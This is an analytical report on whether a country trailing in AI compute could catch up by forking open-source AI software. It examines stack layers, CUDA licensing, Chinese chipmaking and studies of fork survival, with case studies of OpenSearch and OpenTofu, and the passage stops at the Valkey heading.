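# Can a rival erode a country's AI compute lead by forking the same stack? Evidence from open-source infrastructure forks

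## What can and cannot be copied in an AI stack

A fork is a copy of a software project that a group of programmers develops separately from the original, or upstream, project. Open-source licences permit this. Apple, for example, made WebKit, the engine of its Safari browser, by forking an older engine called KHTML. Much of the software behind artificial intelligence is also open source, so a country that trails another in compute, the computing power available for training and running AI models, might try to catch up by forking the leader's software. China and the United States are the main present-day case.

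That software sits in the middle of the AI stack, the layers that run from chip factories and chips through low-level software to trained models. A rival can copy some layers overnight, but it has to rewrite others from scratch and manufacture the rest.

### Hard forks and everyday copies

"Fork" has a second and far more common meaning. A programmer who wants to fix someone else's project on GitHub, the dominant site for hosting open-source code, makes a public copy, edits it and offers the edit back. In *How Has Forking Changed in the Last 20 Years?*, Zhou, Vasilescu and Kästner (2020) call these copies "social forks" and use "hard fork" for the older meaning, a copy that starts a separate and often competing line of development. Karl Fogel makes the same distinction in *Forks*, part of his handbook *Producing Open Source Software*, but he calls the everyday kind a "development fork" and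 mentions that some people use "social fork" for the hard kind.

Hard forks are much rarer than social ones. In June 2019 Zhou and colleagues found more than 114,000 GitHub projects with over 50 forks each, or well over five million copies in total, but their search for hard forks turned up only 15,306. The boundary is blurry because hard forks often grow out of social ones without anybody planning it. A chipmaker that adapts a project to its own hardware could begin by sending its changes upstream and end up maintaining a separate product some years later. Programmers mostly fork because the original does not meet some technical need, but a few split a project so that each version can follow a different country's law. That motive comes closest to the case of a national rival. From here on, "fork" alone means a hard fork.

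The licence makes a fork lawful. Under the Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (2006), the standard most of the industry uses to judge licences, an open-source licence must allow modified versions and may not discriminate against any person or group. It may include a reminder that export laws exist, but it may not impose export restrictions itself. An American company that publishes code under such a licence therefore cannot use the licence to stop a Chinese competitor from using the code.

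### Copying, rewriting and manufacturing

| Layer | What it does | What a rival must do |
|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking equipment and factories | Print circuits on silicon | Manufacture |
| Chips and memory | Do the arithmetic and hold the data | Design, then manufacture |
| Links between chips | Let many chips work on one job | Design, then manufacture |
| Low-level libraries, such as CUDA | Turn mathematical operations into instructions for one make of chip | Rewrite |
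| Frameworks, such as PyTorch | Let researchers build and train models in ordinary code | Copy, or just use |
| Serving software, such as vLLM | Runs a trained model for many users at once | Copy, then adapt to its own chips |
| Trained models | Produce the answers | Copy if the developer has published the weights, otherwise train |
| Operating staff | Keep all of it running | Hire or teach |

"Forking the same stack" therefore covers three acts. Copying costs almost nothing. Rewriting takes years of work by skilled engineers, but no scarce materials. Manufacturing requires more than the plans, including machines that very few companies in the world can make.

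Plans alone are not enough to copy a lithography machine, which uses light to print circuits on silicon wafers. The Dutch company ASML is the only firm that sells the most advanced type, which uses extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. According to TechRepublic's *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’*, each machine costs about $250 million and weighs around 180 tons, and ASML needed nearly two decades to perfect the technology. ASML has never sold one to China. Chinese scientists have tried reverse engineering, the closest hardware equivalent to forking. Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025) revealed that they had built a prototype EUV machine in a guarded laboratory in Shenzhen, with help from former Western engineers who reverse-engineered the original. The prototype is still years from production.

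China has got further with an older technique, immersion deep ultraviolet lithography (DUV), which prints coarser patterns through a layer of water. *Exclusive-China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says* (Potkin, Reuters) identified the maker as Aishengna, a state-owned firm in Shanghai that reportedly planned about five machines for 2026 and roughly 20 for 2027. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) compared the five with ASML's 130 a year. That comparison understates the gap, since analysts at JP Morgan pointed out that producing a handful of tools is far from producing tools that hold their precision and speed over thousands of wafers. The weakness is specific to lithography. In etching and in depositing thin layers, Chinese toolmakers already outsell KLA, a big American supplier.

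An AI chip is a package of parts, as the research group Epoch AI explains in its 2026 comparison of Nvidia, the American market leader, with Huawei, its main Chinese challenger. Logic dies do the calculating. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), made of stacked memory dies, sits beside them, and a slab of silicon called an interposer connects the two with thousands of tiny wires. Patents and secrecy protect the designs, but Huawei could not make Rubin, Nvidia's newest generation, even if it had complete drawings, because a chip is designed for a particular factory's process. Nvidia's manufacturer, TSMC of Taiwan, fits about 224 million transistors into a square millimetre for Rubin, while SMIC, Huawei's manufacturer, manages 113 million on its best process in mass production.

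Huawei has to design its chips around what its suppliers can make. It appears to have shrunk the logic dies of its current flagship, the Ascend 950, because small dies are less likely to contain a defect. One version of the chip probably uses no HBM, because Chinese output was too small when production began. The previous flagship avoided these limits by using foreign parts, which works only as long as Huawei can get them. A teardown found TSMC logic dies and South Korean memory inside it.

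Huawei has more room for its own engineering in the links between chips. Training a large model takes tens of thousands of chips, which sit idle whenever data arrives late. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 Ascend chips across 16 racks into one fast system, while Nvidia's comparable rack joins 72. Epoch AI considers linking chips arguably the area where Huawei competes best. But *Stack battles* (2026), an analysis by the Brussels think tank Bruegel, cites estimates that Huawei's approach uses two to four times as much energy for the same output.

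### Where the software divides

CUDA is Nvidia's proprietary platform for programming its chips. It includes large libraries of kernels, which are small programs that each carry out one operation, such as multiplying matrices, on a particular kind of chip. Developers can use CUDA for free, which Bruegel describes as a classic way to maximise adoption and lock in demand for the hardware. But Nvidia's end-user licence agreement (*EULA*, 2026) restricts what they can do with it. They may adapt the sample code, but with narrow exceptions they may not copy, modify or reverse-engineer the rest, and they may build applications only for systems with Nvidia processors.

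Instead of rewriting CUDA, a rival could build a translation layer, which converts programs already prepared for Nvidia's chips to run on others. Another clause in Nvidia's licence forbids users to reverse-engineer the output of its tools for that purpose. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia bans using translation layers for CUDA software*, the clause appears to be aimed at ZLUDA, a translation-layer project, and perhaps at some Chinese chipmakers. Nvidia can also end the licence if it decides to stop providing CUDA in a country, and users there must then destroy their copies. A licence that meets the open-source standard could not contain such a term.

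The Santa Clara County courts with jurisdiction over the agreement might struggle to enforce it against a chipmaker in Shenzhen, but the technical obstacle matters more. PyTorch, the leading open-source framework for building AI models, contains some kernels whose copyright belongs to Nvidia and the researcher Tri Dao, under a licence that lets anybody reuse them. Huawei may lawfully copy those files, but they are written for CUDA, so somebody would have to write equivalents for its Ascend chips. Even if Nvidia published all of CUDA, a rival would gain useful worked examples but still have most of the rewriting to do. Huawei has done a good part of it in CANN, its counterpart to CUDA, which it decided in 2025 to make open source. Chinese chip software was still prone to bugs and poorly documented when Epoch AI assessed it in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*.

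Parts of PyTorch can be copied, while others depend on software that a rival would have to rewrite. The volunteers behind Debian, a free operating system, check the licence of everything they distribute, and Debian's *pytorch 2.12.0+dfsg-1~exp1* (2026) documents one PyTorch release. Most of the code carries the BSD-3-Clause licence, which lets anyone change and redistribute it if they keep the copyright notice and do not use the contributors' names to endorse the result. Debian builds two packages from this code. The version for ordinary processors goes into its main, fully free collection, while the version for Nvidia's chips goes into a separate section because it depends on the "non-free CUDA toolkit".

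A Chinese company could fork PyTorch at any time but has little reason to. In 2023 Huawei joined the foundation that governs PyTorch, with a policy of working "upstream first", meaning that it puts its changes into the shared original. Its engineers have been adding support for Ascend chips there, and a small plug-in connects PyTorch to CANN. In September 2026 Alibaba Cloud and the chip designer Cambricon each gained a seat on the foundation's governing board, according to the Linux Foundation's press release *Alibaba Cloud, Ant Group, Cambricon and Huawei Come Together in Shanghai* (2026). The press release also gives the number of Chinese organisations contributing to the foundation's projects as more than 250. That figure presumably includes very small contributors, so the board seats are firmer evidence of involvement. At this layer of the stack, Chinese companies help to run the original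 project, and a fork would mean giving up that role.

A rival can copy serving software in much the same way. The PyTorch Foundation also hosts vLLM, which runs trained models for users, and Ray, which spreads work over many machines. A rival can take both as they are, then add the parts that support its own chips.

A trained model consists mainly of weights, the numbers set during training. Some developers, including the Chinese companies Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, and DeepSeek, let anyone download their weights, which are then called open weights. Others keep the weights on their own servers, so a rival has to train its own model, perhaps on the outputs of the closed one, a method called distillation. Even open weights are an incomplete copy, because anyone can run or adjust the model but nobody can recover from the weights alone the data and decisions that went into making it.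 Debian's volunteers remove pre-trained networks from the PyTorch package because they do not regard such files as free software.

A rival also cannot copy engineers' tacit knowledge, the know-how that no document records. It can acquire this only by hiring the engineers or learning from its own mistakes. The clearest example is China's EUV prototype. Its builders had parts from ASML machines to study, but a source told Reuters that the work would have been impossible without the engineers China had recruited from ASML, according to heise online's *China is said to have a functioning EUV lithography system*. Some of those engineers reportedly work under false names.

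### Whose lead it is

A country's compute lead is the ratio of the compute it controls to the compute a rival controls. Analysts usually measure compute in H100-equivalents. They divide a chip's peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic by that of Nvidia's 2022 H100 chip, then multiply by the number of chips. One million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

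"Under its control" is a loose phrase, because governments own little of this hardware. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. That count misses some owners, but an earlier study of more than 500 AI supercomputers, quoted by Human Progress, also found growing corporate ownership. Companies' share of the computing power rose from about 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, and the United States had about three quarters of the total.

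In Epoch AI's catalogue of chip owners, "China" likewise means companies based there, not the Chinese state. Even the "sovereign AI" projects that governments outside the United States support, which made up about 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025, seem to belong mostly to companies. Ownership is also a poor guide to who uses the chips. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute, and Chinese firms can rent compute in data centres abroad, which the catalogue does not count as Chinese.

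The US government therefore influences the American lead through law and procurement. It can restrict what companies export, and CUDA's licence obliges every user to comply with those rules, though the law's reach differs between layers of the stack. As a buyer, the government has little leverage beyond its spending. Nvidia states that it developed CUDA "entirely at private expense", and American agencies use it under the same restrictions as other customers. The Chinese government influences its companies through subsidies, cheap energy and purchasing rules that favour domestic chips. Firms in both countries have their own commercial interests. Nvidia would like to sell to China, and a Chinese laboratory may well prefer Nvidia's chips to Huawei's.

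### Three meanings of "erode"

Eroding a compute lead can mean that the rival gains capability in absolute terms, that the ratio of the leader's compute to the rival's shrinks, or that the delay shrinks, where the delay is the time since the leader had what the rival has now. One of these can easily happen without the others. Suppose a leader's compute has doubled every year, from 10 units three years ago to 80 today, and a rival has 10 today. The ratio is then eight to one and the delay is three years.

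| | Leader | Rival | Ratio | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 80 | 10 | 8 | 3 years |
| Next year, case A | 200 | 20 | 10 | 3 years |
| Next year, case B | 60 | 10 | 6 | 4 years |
| Next year, case C | 480 | 40 | 12 | 2 years |

In case A, the rival has doubled its compute and can do things it could not do before, yet the ratio has grown and the delay is unchanged. In case B, the leader has retired old chips faster than it bought new ones, so the ratio falls although the rival has gained nothing, and the delay lengthens by a year. In case C, the rival jumps to the level the leader had two years earlier, but the leader grows even faster, so the delay shrinks while the ratio widens. As long as the leader has been growing, the delay cannot shrink unless the rival's own compute grows, because a rival whose compute stays flat falls another year behind every year.

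When the leader grows by a steady factor *g* each year and the rival trails by *d* years, the ratio between them is *g* to the power *d*. A three-year delay means a ratio of 8 if the leader doubles every year and 27 if it triples. Huawei, for example, will nearly double its output of Ascend chips in 2026 and still produce less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia, by Epoch AI's estimate. Its chips' lag will hold steady at three to four years until at least 2030, but the gap in performance per chip will widen from about sevenfold on paper now to roughly 17.5-fold next year.

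H100-equivalents measure theoretical speed, but real work achieves only part of it, a share known as utilisation. A rival that improves its software can raise utilisation and get more done with the same chips, without changing its H100-equivalent count.

### What could decide a fork's fate

Four factors recur in the history of forks, and the most obvious is the code. A fork starts with all the code the original project had on the day of the copy, but its developers must then match the original's later improvements or produce better ones. Fogel's example in *Forks* is EGCS, a fork of the widely used GCC compiler. Its developers took in improvements faster than GCC's maintainers did, and GCC eventually adopted the fork's code. Forking can also duplicate work. Zhou and colleagues mention that the developers of Marlin, a program that controls 3D printers, fixed a fault two years after a fork's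 developers had fixed it.

A platform has a network effect when it becomes more valuable to each user as more users, developers and compatible products join it. A fork with excellent code can still fail because newcomers choose the platform that most others already use. Bruegel describes this cycle for CUDA, in which developers write for Nvidia's chips because most people have them, and the growing library of ready-made code gives the next buyer a reason to choose Nvidia. A protected home market might be big enough to start a second cycle, but Bruegel treats whether China's is big enough as an open question.

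A fork needs developers who understand the code well enough to change it. Fogel thinks a fork is unlikely to last long if it fails to draw developers away from the original, and he advises anyone predicting the outcome to look at who joins.

Institutions are the employers, foundations and governments that pay those people and own what nobody can copy, such as trademarks, money and hardware. They can stop a fork before it starts. When one company funds most of a project's developers and opposes a fork, its staff are unlikely to take part, even those who privately want to.

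## How often forks survive

The two main studies of how forks turn out include only forks that had already made some progress, so their encouraging results may not apply to a newly planned fork. In one study, about three quarters of the forks were still alive when checked. In the other, more than half either outlasted the original project or continued alongside it. The studies also differ by a factor of about eight on how often the fork and the original both survive.

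### Forks famous enough for Wikipedia

The open-source writer David A. Wheeler listed four ways a fork can end: the fork dies, the original dies, the two merge, or both carry on, typically by serving different needs. He expected most forks to die, because announcing a fork is easy and keeping it going takes a lot of work. In *A Comprehensive Study of Software Forks*, Robles and González-Barahona (2012) added a fifth outcome, in which both projects die, and counted how often each outcome occurred.

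In August 2011 the researchers searched the English Wikipedia for "software fork", checked about 1,500 pages by hand, and found 220 forks that met their criteria. Each had to have a new name, its own copy of the code, its own website and mailing lists, and a developer community separate from the original's. They counted a project as dead if they found no activity since mid-2010. The reported outcomes add up to 218 forks, and the percentages match that total.

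| Outcome | Forks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Both carried on | 95 | 43.6% |
| The original died | 65 | 29.8% |
| The fork died | 30 | 13.8% |
| Both died | 19 | 8.7% |
| They merged | 7 | 3.2% |
| Other | 2 | 0.9% |

Originals in this sample died about twice as often as forks, contrary to Wheeler's guess. Zhou and colleagues accidentally swapped the two figures in their 2020 summary of the study, so the summary gives the opposite impression.

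In 44 of those 65 cases, the original had already stopped or looked likely to, so the fork rescued the project rather than beating it. Apache, for example, took over from a web server whose home institution had stopped developing it. Excluding these rescues, the fork died in 30 cases and the original in 21, so a fork of a healthy project was slightly more likely to die than to outlast the original, and even more likely to coexist with it.

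All 44 forks in the sample that began as rescues are counted as successes. The sample probably leaves out failed rescues, because people write Wikipedia articles about Apache and not about attempts that were abandoned after a few months.

Mergers were rare, and they often amounted to dropping one of the two projects. Linux developers forked the GNU project's C library, which almost every program needs, and went back to the GNU version after it improved. They could not add their own changes to it, because nobody could establish who had written what and GNU is strict about copyright records.

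### Forks on GitHub

By June 2019 GitHub had recorded 47 million forks of both kinds, and Zhou and colleagues wrote a program to find the hard ones. It began by picking out every copy that met at least one of these conditions:

- its description contained the words "fork of"
- outsiders had sent it at least three pull requests, which are offers of changes to the code
- it had at least 100 commits (recorded changes) of its own
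- its development had gone on for more than a year
- its name differed clearly from the original's

This gave 63,314 candidates. The program then removed three quarters of them: coursework and document collections, forks with fewer than three stars (GitHub's equivalent of a "like"), forks that had merged 30% or more of their commits into the original, and forks owned by a main contributor to the original. The remaining 15,306 are roughly one in 3,000 forks on GitHub.

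The researchers inspected a random 300 of these by hand and judged that 14 were probably not hard forks, which puts the program's accuracy at about 95%. They could find only three known hard forks on GitHub to test whether the program missed any. It caught all three, but that is far too small a sample to estimate how many it missed overall.

To find out what happened to each fork, the researchers plotted its commits and the original's over time. They printed 100 of these plots on cards, sorted the cards into groups, and repeated this with new batches until no new patterns appeared. They then used a program to classify the full set by these patterns. The results fall into six outcomes.

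| State of the original at the time of the fork | What happened next | Forks | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Both stayed active | 723 | 4.7% |
| Active | The fork outlasted the original | 7,280 | 47.6% |
| Active | The fork did not outlast the original | 6,251 | 40.8% |
| Dead | The fork got going and the original stayed dead | 576 | 3.8% |
| Dead | The fork got going and the original came back | 56 | 0.4% |
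| Dead | The fork soon faded | 420 | 2.7% |

Zhou and colleagues condense these into three figures: both projects were active in 8.8% of cases, the fork outlived the original in 47.6%, and the fork faded in 43.6%. The 8.8% is too high because it includes 576 forks of dead projects that stayed dead, where only the fork was active. The matching rows of their table add up to 1,355 forks, which fits the 8.8%, though their text says 1,157, presumably a misprint. Removing the 576 leaves 779 pairs, or 5%, which is also the figure Zhou and colleagues gave in their conference slides.

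The 47.6% is also easy to misread, because a fork "outlived" the original if its activity went on for longer, whether or not anybody was still working on it in 2019. If the original stopped in 2015 and the fork in 2016, the fork counts as having outlived it. The standard was even lower for forks of dead projects, where more than two quarters of activity counted as a success.

### Why the two studies disagree

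Both projects survived in 44% of the Wikipedia cases and 5% of the GitHub cases. Most of that gap probably comes from how the samples were selected. A fork has to be fairly well known before anyone mentions it on Wikipedia, and people tend to write about rival projects that are both thriving. The GitHub sample's threshold of three stars is much lower.

The two studies also define a fork differently. The first criterion in Robles and González-Barahona's Wikipedia study was a new name. Only about 36% of the GitHub forks in Zhou's sample had changed theirs, so nearly two thirds would not have met it.

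Survival counts also depend on when a study was done. The Wikipedia study checked whether each project had been active at all in the previous year or so. Around 20 of its forks had started each year since 2003, so many had not had long to fail. Zhou and colleagues followed each pair's whole history, which shows slow declines better, but they too could count only the projects that had died by 2019. Either study would find fewer survivors if it were repeated today on the same projects.

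A fork of major infrastructure by a large company or a government looks more like the Wikipedia cases, so 44% is the more relevant starting estimate for the chance of coexistence. It is probably still too high, because forks that failed early would rarely have been recorded on Wikipedia.

The number of hard forks depends heavily on how researchers define them. *Exploring Trends and Practices of Forks in Open-Source Software Repositories* (Hadian, Ghari and colleagues, 2022) examined 75 families of Java projects, comprising 3,405 originals and forks, and varied how much of its own work a fork had to send back to count as an everyday copy rather than a hard fork. The team counted 919 hard forks when a single commit was enough and 1,634 when a fork had to send back everything. The team included Zhou, whose earlier program had labelled only 176 projects in these families as hard forks, using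 a 30% cut-off that the team admits nobody had rigorously justified.

The Java study measured how busy forks were, not whether they survived. Hard forks and everyday copies differed in commits per day when the researchers pooled all the families, but the difference was significant in at most ten of the 75 individual families, depending on the cut-off. A few very large families seem to have driven the pooled result, which is a reason to be wary of any average over thousands of forks.

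### Forks of dead projects

Zhou's table implies that hard forks of dead projects got going in 632 of 1,052 cases, so a fork seems to have a decent chance of reviving a dead project. Coelho and Valente (2017) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Why Modern Open Source Projects Fail*, which started from failed projects rather than from forks. They took GitHub's 5,000 most popular projects, identified 104 that had failed according to their own developers or documentation, and checked whether any fork had taken over.

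Hardly any of the failed projects had a popular fork. The median failed project had 400 forks, but for three quarters of the projects, the most popular fork had 13 stars or fewer. Two forks stood out. One was a rewritten audio player with 1,080 stars and 70 contributors, and the other was Google's programming tool for Android, with 6,178 stars.

The two results are compatible because Zhou's program counted a rescue only once somebody had put real work into it, while Coelho and Valente also counted the dead projects that nobody seriously tried to save. So a determined rescue has a fair chance of lasting at least half a year, but most dead projects never get one.

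The most common cause of failure, in 27 of the 104 cases, was a stronger competitor, often one from the company that ran the surrounding platform (Google in seven cases and Apple in five). The main developer's lack of time and lack of interest accounted for 18 cases each. Coelho and Valente also looked at 348 projects that had nearly stopped. Only 35 showed signs of recovery a year later, and 14 of those had brought in new core developers. People who wanted to keep maintaining the code could do so without forking it, provided that the owner let them join the project.

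### The newest and largest sample

In *Mind the Gap*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 5.8 million forks of 2,000 of GitHub's most popular projects. They kept a fork if it had a commit in the past year, at least ten stars and at least 100 commits of its own. Only 3,820 forks qualified, or about one in 1,500. (The paper reports 0.08%, but its own counts give 0.07% of all the forks, or 0.13% of those left after excluding projects that were not code.) More than half of the 2,000 original projects had no qualifying fork. Of the projects that had at least one, a fifth accounted for about 63% of all qualifying forks.

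This covers only forks that were alive in 2025, so it can't give a survival rate. Nobody knows how many serious forks of the same projects had already died. It is more useful as evidence of how living forks behave. The median fork offered only about 7% of its commits to the original project, even though originals accepted about 90% of the pull requests they received. Some of the other commits would have been useful only to the fork, but forks evidently do most of their work on their own.

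Improvements can spread quickly when developers share them. Zhu and colleagues traced 33,767 commits and found that the median time from writing a commit to its adoption by the last participating fork was about three days. A fork that stays close to its original can therefore be only days behind. But many forks do not stay close. In the GitHub data from 2019, only about one hard fork in six had ever exchanged code with its original, and several owners told Zhou's team that they had meant to merge or keep up but had not done so. Exchanging code also becomes harder as the two versions diverge.

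A fork that falls behind can also miss security fixes. Zhu's team manually reviewed 153 cases in which one project in a family had a security-related fix that another might need, and confirmed 83 potential holes that were still open. One well-known case involved tokio-tar, a fork of a library for unpacking archive files. It had become the most widely used fork in its family, but its maintainers had effectively abandoned it by the time somebody found a serious flaw in 2025. Its users had to move to another fork to get the fix.

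### Forks that no one counts

Zhou's and Zhu's teams both relied on GitHub's fork records, which have large gaps. *Forking Without Clicking* (2020) gives the example of the Linux kernel. GitHub hosts several full copies of the kernel's history without listing them as forks, because kernel developers mostly work elsewhere and copy the code by other means. *Did You Forkget It?* (2025) traced forks that may contain known security flaws to 312 hosting sites.

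The gap matters here because neither study would include a Chinese company's fork if the company kept it on a domestic site or its own servers. *Deforking the World of Code* (2026) offers a way around this by matching projects on the commits they share, which can link forks across sites even after the formal connection is cut. It agrees with GitHub's records in 99% of the cases where its data covers both projects. So far it only identifies related projects, and someone would still have to determine which ones survived. It would also miss any code that a company never publishes.

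### Alive but smaller

A fork can survive for years without coming close to the original in popularity or activity. In *Variant Forks*, Businge, Zerouali and colleagues (2022) surveyed the maintainers of 105 forks that were still active alongside their originals. These forks were successful, and many were quite popular, but the originals as a group had more stars, pull requests, reported issues and commits.

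Users are slow to move as well. Businge, Decan and colleagues, in *An Empirical Investigation of Forks as Variants in npm*, examined 12,813 forks of 10,743 projects on npm, the main library of reusable JavaScript code. The originals generally had more releases and more npm packages that depended on them. There were exceptions, such as selenium-server, a fork with 2,046 dependent packages when the original had only 97. But users usually stay with what they already have, even after its developers stop maintaining it. According to *An Overview and Catalogue of Dependency Challenges in Open Source Software* (2024), most npm projects that rely on an abandoned library never remove or replace it.

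Forks also don't seem to hurt the original project. In *Forking Around*, Dhasmana, Roy and colleagues (2021) studied young projects in the Apache Software Foundation's training programme and found that the odds of success were nearly four times as high for projects that had a hard fork. They had expected successful projects to have fewer. They defined a hard fork loosely, as any fork that had accepted two pull requests, and the likely explanation is that good projects attract forks. Still, the result counts against the idea that a fork by itself weakens the project it came from.

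The bigger problem with applying any of these rates to a national rival is that the forks studied are very different from those a government would care about. In the survey of 105 living forks, about three quarters of respondents said one person had decided to create the fork, and only three gave legal reasons. The Wikipedia sample has 20 forks that companies made for commercial reasons and 24 that arose from legal issues, but the legal group mixes disputes over licences and trademarks with changes in the law. None of the studies lists state-backed forks separately, and there may not have been any.

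Money and staff would presumably improve a fork's chances, since so many projects die when one person loses interest. A shortage of hardware could lower those chances, but the effect can't be estimated from these samples because most of the projects in them need little more than a laptop. Forks backed by large companies, such as OpenSearch, OpenTofu and Valkey, and software that a company built under sanctions, such as Huawei's operating system HarmonyOS, are closer to the case of a national rival, but there are too few of them to calculate a survival rate.

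## OpenSearch, OpenTofu and Valkey compared

OpenSearch, OpenTofu and Valkey each began after a company moved its open-source program to a more restrictive licence. *The New Dynamics of Open Source* (Foster, 2024) compared the contributors to each fork with those to its original. Only Valkey drew most of its early developers from the original. All three forks are still active in 2026, but none has driven its original out of use.

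### The programs and their new licences

Elasticsearch, made by Elastic, is a search engine that other companies build into their systems. Online shops use it to find products, and IT departments use it to search server logs. HashiCorp's Terraform sets up computing infrastructure. An engineer writes text files listing the servers and networks a company needs, and Terraform creates them at a cloud provider. Redis, made by a company of the same name, keeps data in a computer's memory instead of on disk so that a website can fetch it quickly.

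The three companies had similar complaints about competitors, including cloud providers such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), selling services based on these programs without doing a fair share of the development. Each company switched to licences that let people read the code but restrict competing commercial use, so the programs no longer met the open-source standard. The switch applied only to new versions. Anyone could still copy the last open version, which is how all three forks began.

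| Original | Licence change | Fork | Who started the fork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticsearch | February 2021 | OpenSearch, April 2021 | Amazon |
| Terraform | August 2023 | OpenTofu, September 2023 | Companies that used Terraform, under the Linux Foundation |
| Redis | March 2024 | Valkey, eight days later | Redis contributors and their employers, under the Linux Foundation |

The Linux Foundation is a non-profit that hosts open-source projects on behalf of many companies, so that no single company can change the licence or the rules.

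Most moves to non-open licences do not lead to a lasting fork. Foster counted about 18 projects that companies had moved to such licences since 2018, and found sustained forks of only five. She compared three of these and left out the other two because they came from the same decisions by Elastic and HashiCorp as OpenSearch and OpenTofu. *Power Dynamics, Rug Pulls, and Other Corporate Impacts on OSS Sustainability* (Foster, 2026) points out that MongoDB, a database company, started the wave in 2018 and never faced a fork. Because her three cases are all forks that survived, they can show how such forks work but not how often they succeed.

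### How Foster matched code to employers

Foster downloaded every commit to each project's main repository over set periods, usually a year, and counted the lines each commit added or deleted. To identify the programmers' employers, she used a script that read the company in each person's GitHub profile and the domain of their email address. She looked up anyone it couldn't identify by hand, on LinkedIn or by asking people in the projects. To keep that manageable, she covered only regular contributors, meaning people with at least ten commits in a period for Elasticsearch and OpenSearch, or five for the other projects.

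Neither measure is reliable alone. Google's employees appear to have written 41% of the lines added to Valkey in its first six months, but most of those lines came from two formatting changes. The counts also leave out planning, support and code in a project's other repositories. Foster's percentages are shares of all the work, but her tables give employers only for regular contributors. Occasional contributors did the rest, and the lack of data on their employers matters most for OpenSearch.

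### OpenSearch

Elastic's employees wrote at least 95% of the lines added to Elasticsearch before and after the licence change. Elasticsearch had hardly any outside developers for a fork to attract, so Amazon had to build a developer base almost from scratch. Nine people who had contributed to Elasticsearch in the year before the change later worked on OpenSearch, and five of them were already Amazon employees. One had moved from Elastic to Amazon a few months earlier and probably brought useful knowledge of the code.

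In OpenSearch's first year, seven regular contributors from Amazon wrote 80% of the added lines. In the year to September 2024, there were 40 of them, and they wrote 63%. Foster's figures only weakly support her conclusion that the project was gradually becoming more diverse. Regular contributors from outside Amazon increased their share of added lines from 7% to just 11%, and one engineer at the data company Aiven wrote about three quarters of that. Most of the remaining shift was towards occasional contributors, some of whom may also work for Amazon. By number of commits, the share from Amazon's regular contributors rose from 34% to 49%.

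Elastic gained developers despite the fork. It had 67 regular contributors in the year before the licence change and 99 in the year to August 2024. In that later year, they made about eight times as many commits as Amazon's 40 regular contributors, though this ratio is rough because the two projects may divide their code between repositories differently.

OpenSearch did not take many customers from Elasticsearch either, at least at first. In *The Post-Valkey World* (2024), the analyst firm RedMonk judged that OpenSearch had substantial usage but had not reduced Elasticsearch's popularity much. RedMonk's main explanation was that none of Amazon's big cloud competitors had joined the project. A company choosing between the two had to judge whether Amazon, which had hundreds of other products, or Elastic, which specialised in search, would improve its product more over the next several years.

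Amazon handed OpenSearch to the Linux Foundation in September 2024. OpenSearch's press release (2026) lists IBM, SAP and Uber alongside AWS among its leading members, and says the physics laboratory CERN runs the software on 1.4 petabytes of data. It also reports more than two billion downloads, but automated systems download the same software repeatedly, so this figure doesn't measure the number of users. In a separate post, OpenSearch claims more than 400 contributing organisations. Foster's last count found only six regular outside contributors, so most of the 400 probably contribute very little.

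On speed, the fork is competitive. AWS paid the security firm Trail of Bits to compare the two engines, and Trail of Bits' *Benchmarking OpenSearch and Elasticsearch* (2025) describes tests on fresh AWS servers every day for about two weeks. OpenSearch was 1.6 times as fast overall on a general set of queries, but the average hides very uneven results:

| Type of query | OpenSearch 2.17.1 compared with Elasticsearch 8.15.4 |
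|---|---|
| Text search | 2.4 times slower |
| Sorting | About equal |
| Numerical ranges | About equal |
| Grouping by term | 3.4 times faster |
| Grouping by date | 16.6 times faster |

A company that mostly searches text would have been better off with Elasticsearch. Elastic's own comparison found Elasticsearch 40% to 140% faster at handling logs, according to BigData Boutique's *Elasticsearch vs OpenSearch*. An engineer's review, *Elasticsearch Benchmarking, Part 2*, found that Elastic's set-up did not index how often words occur or where. This made some queries about 490 times faster, because the engine no longer ranked the answers, but it made searches for exact phrases about 1,875 times slower. Both vendors' headline figures depend heavily on what they chose to measure.

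Elasticsearch and OpenSearch have diverged in features such as vector search, which finds items with similar meanings and is common in AI applications. But both still rely on Lucene, an open-source search library that neither project forked. OpenSearch's developers therefore get core improvements from Lucene, much as Chinese companies get them from PyTorch, and have to maintain only the layers above it.

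### OpenTofu

Terraform also had almost no outside developers. In the year before the licence change, two regular contributors from outside HashiCorp made a total of 13 commits, while HashiCorp's staff made 971. More than 100 companies and 1,000 individuals signed a manifesto asking HashiCorp to reverse the change. When it did not, 31 people at 11 organisations developed the fork, OpenTofu, in its first year, and none of them had ever contributed to Terraform.

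Three small companies wrote most of the lines added to OpenTofu. Spacelift's ten contributors wrote 55%, env0's six wrote 17% and Scalr's three wrote 8%. All three companies sell services that help customers run Terraform, so the new licence directly threatened their business. Scalr's product, for example, still supports Terraform only up to version 1.5.7, the last open version, and uses OpenTofu for anything newer. The companies knew from daily use how Terraform should behave, which may be why they could take over the code without help from its original developers.

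HashiCorp's developers made 1,620 commits in the year after the fork, about three times as many as OpenTofu's regular contributors. OpenTofu has nevertheless added features that Terraform still lacked in November 2026, according to Scalr's *OpenTofu vs Terraform*. The best known is built-in encryption of the state file, where the program records everything it has set up. Terraform also has features that OpenTofu lacks, including some that work only with HashiCorp's paid service.

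Divergence between Terraform and OpenTofu could also do the most harm in the state file, because a tool that cannot read that file cannot safely take over a running system. OpenTofu handles state files from around Terraform 1.5 well. Switching is presumably harder for a company that has kept upgrading Terraform since then, and it will get harder as the two formats change.

Evidence of adoption is thin and comes mostly from interested parties. env0's *OpenTofu vs Terraform* (2026) names Boeing, Capital One and AMD as users. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), a branch of the Linux Foundation, accepted OpenTofu in April 2025 at its entry level, "Sandbox", according to CNCF's *OpenTofu* page. CNCF (2026) describes Sandbox projects as being in their earliest stages, with no guarantee of promotion.

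### Valkey

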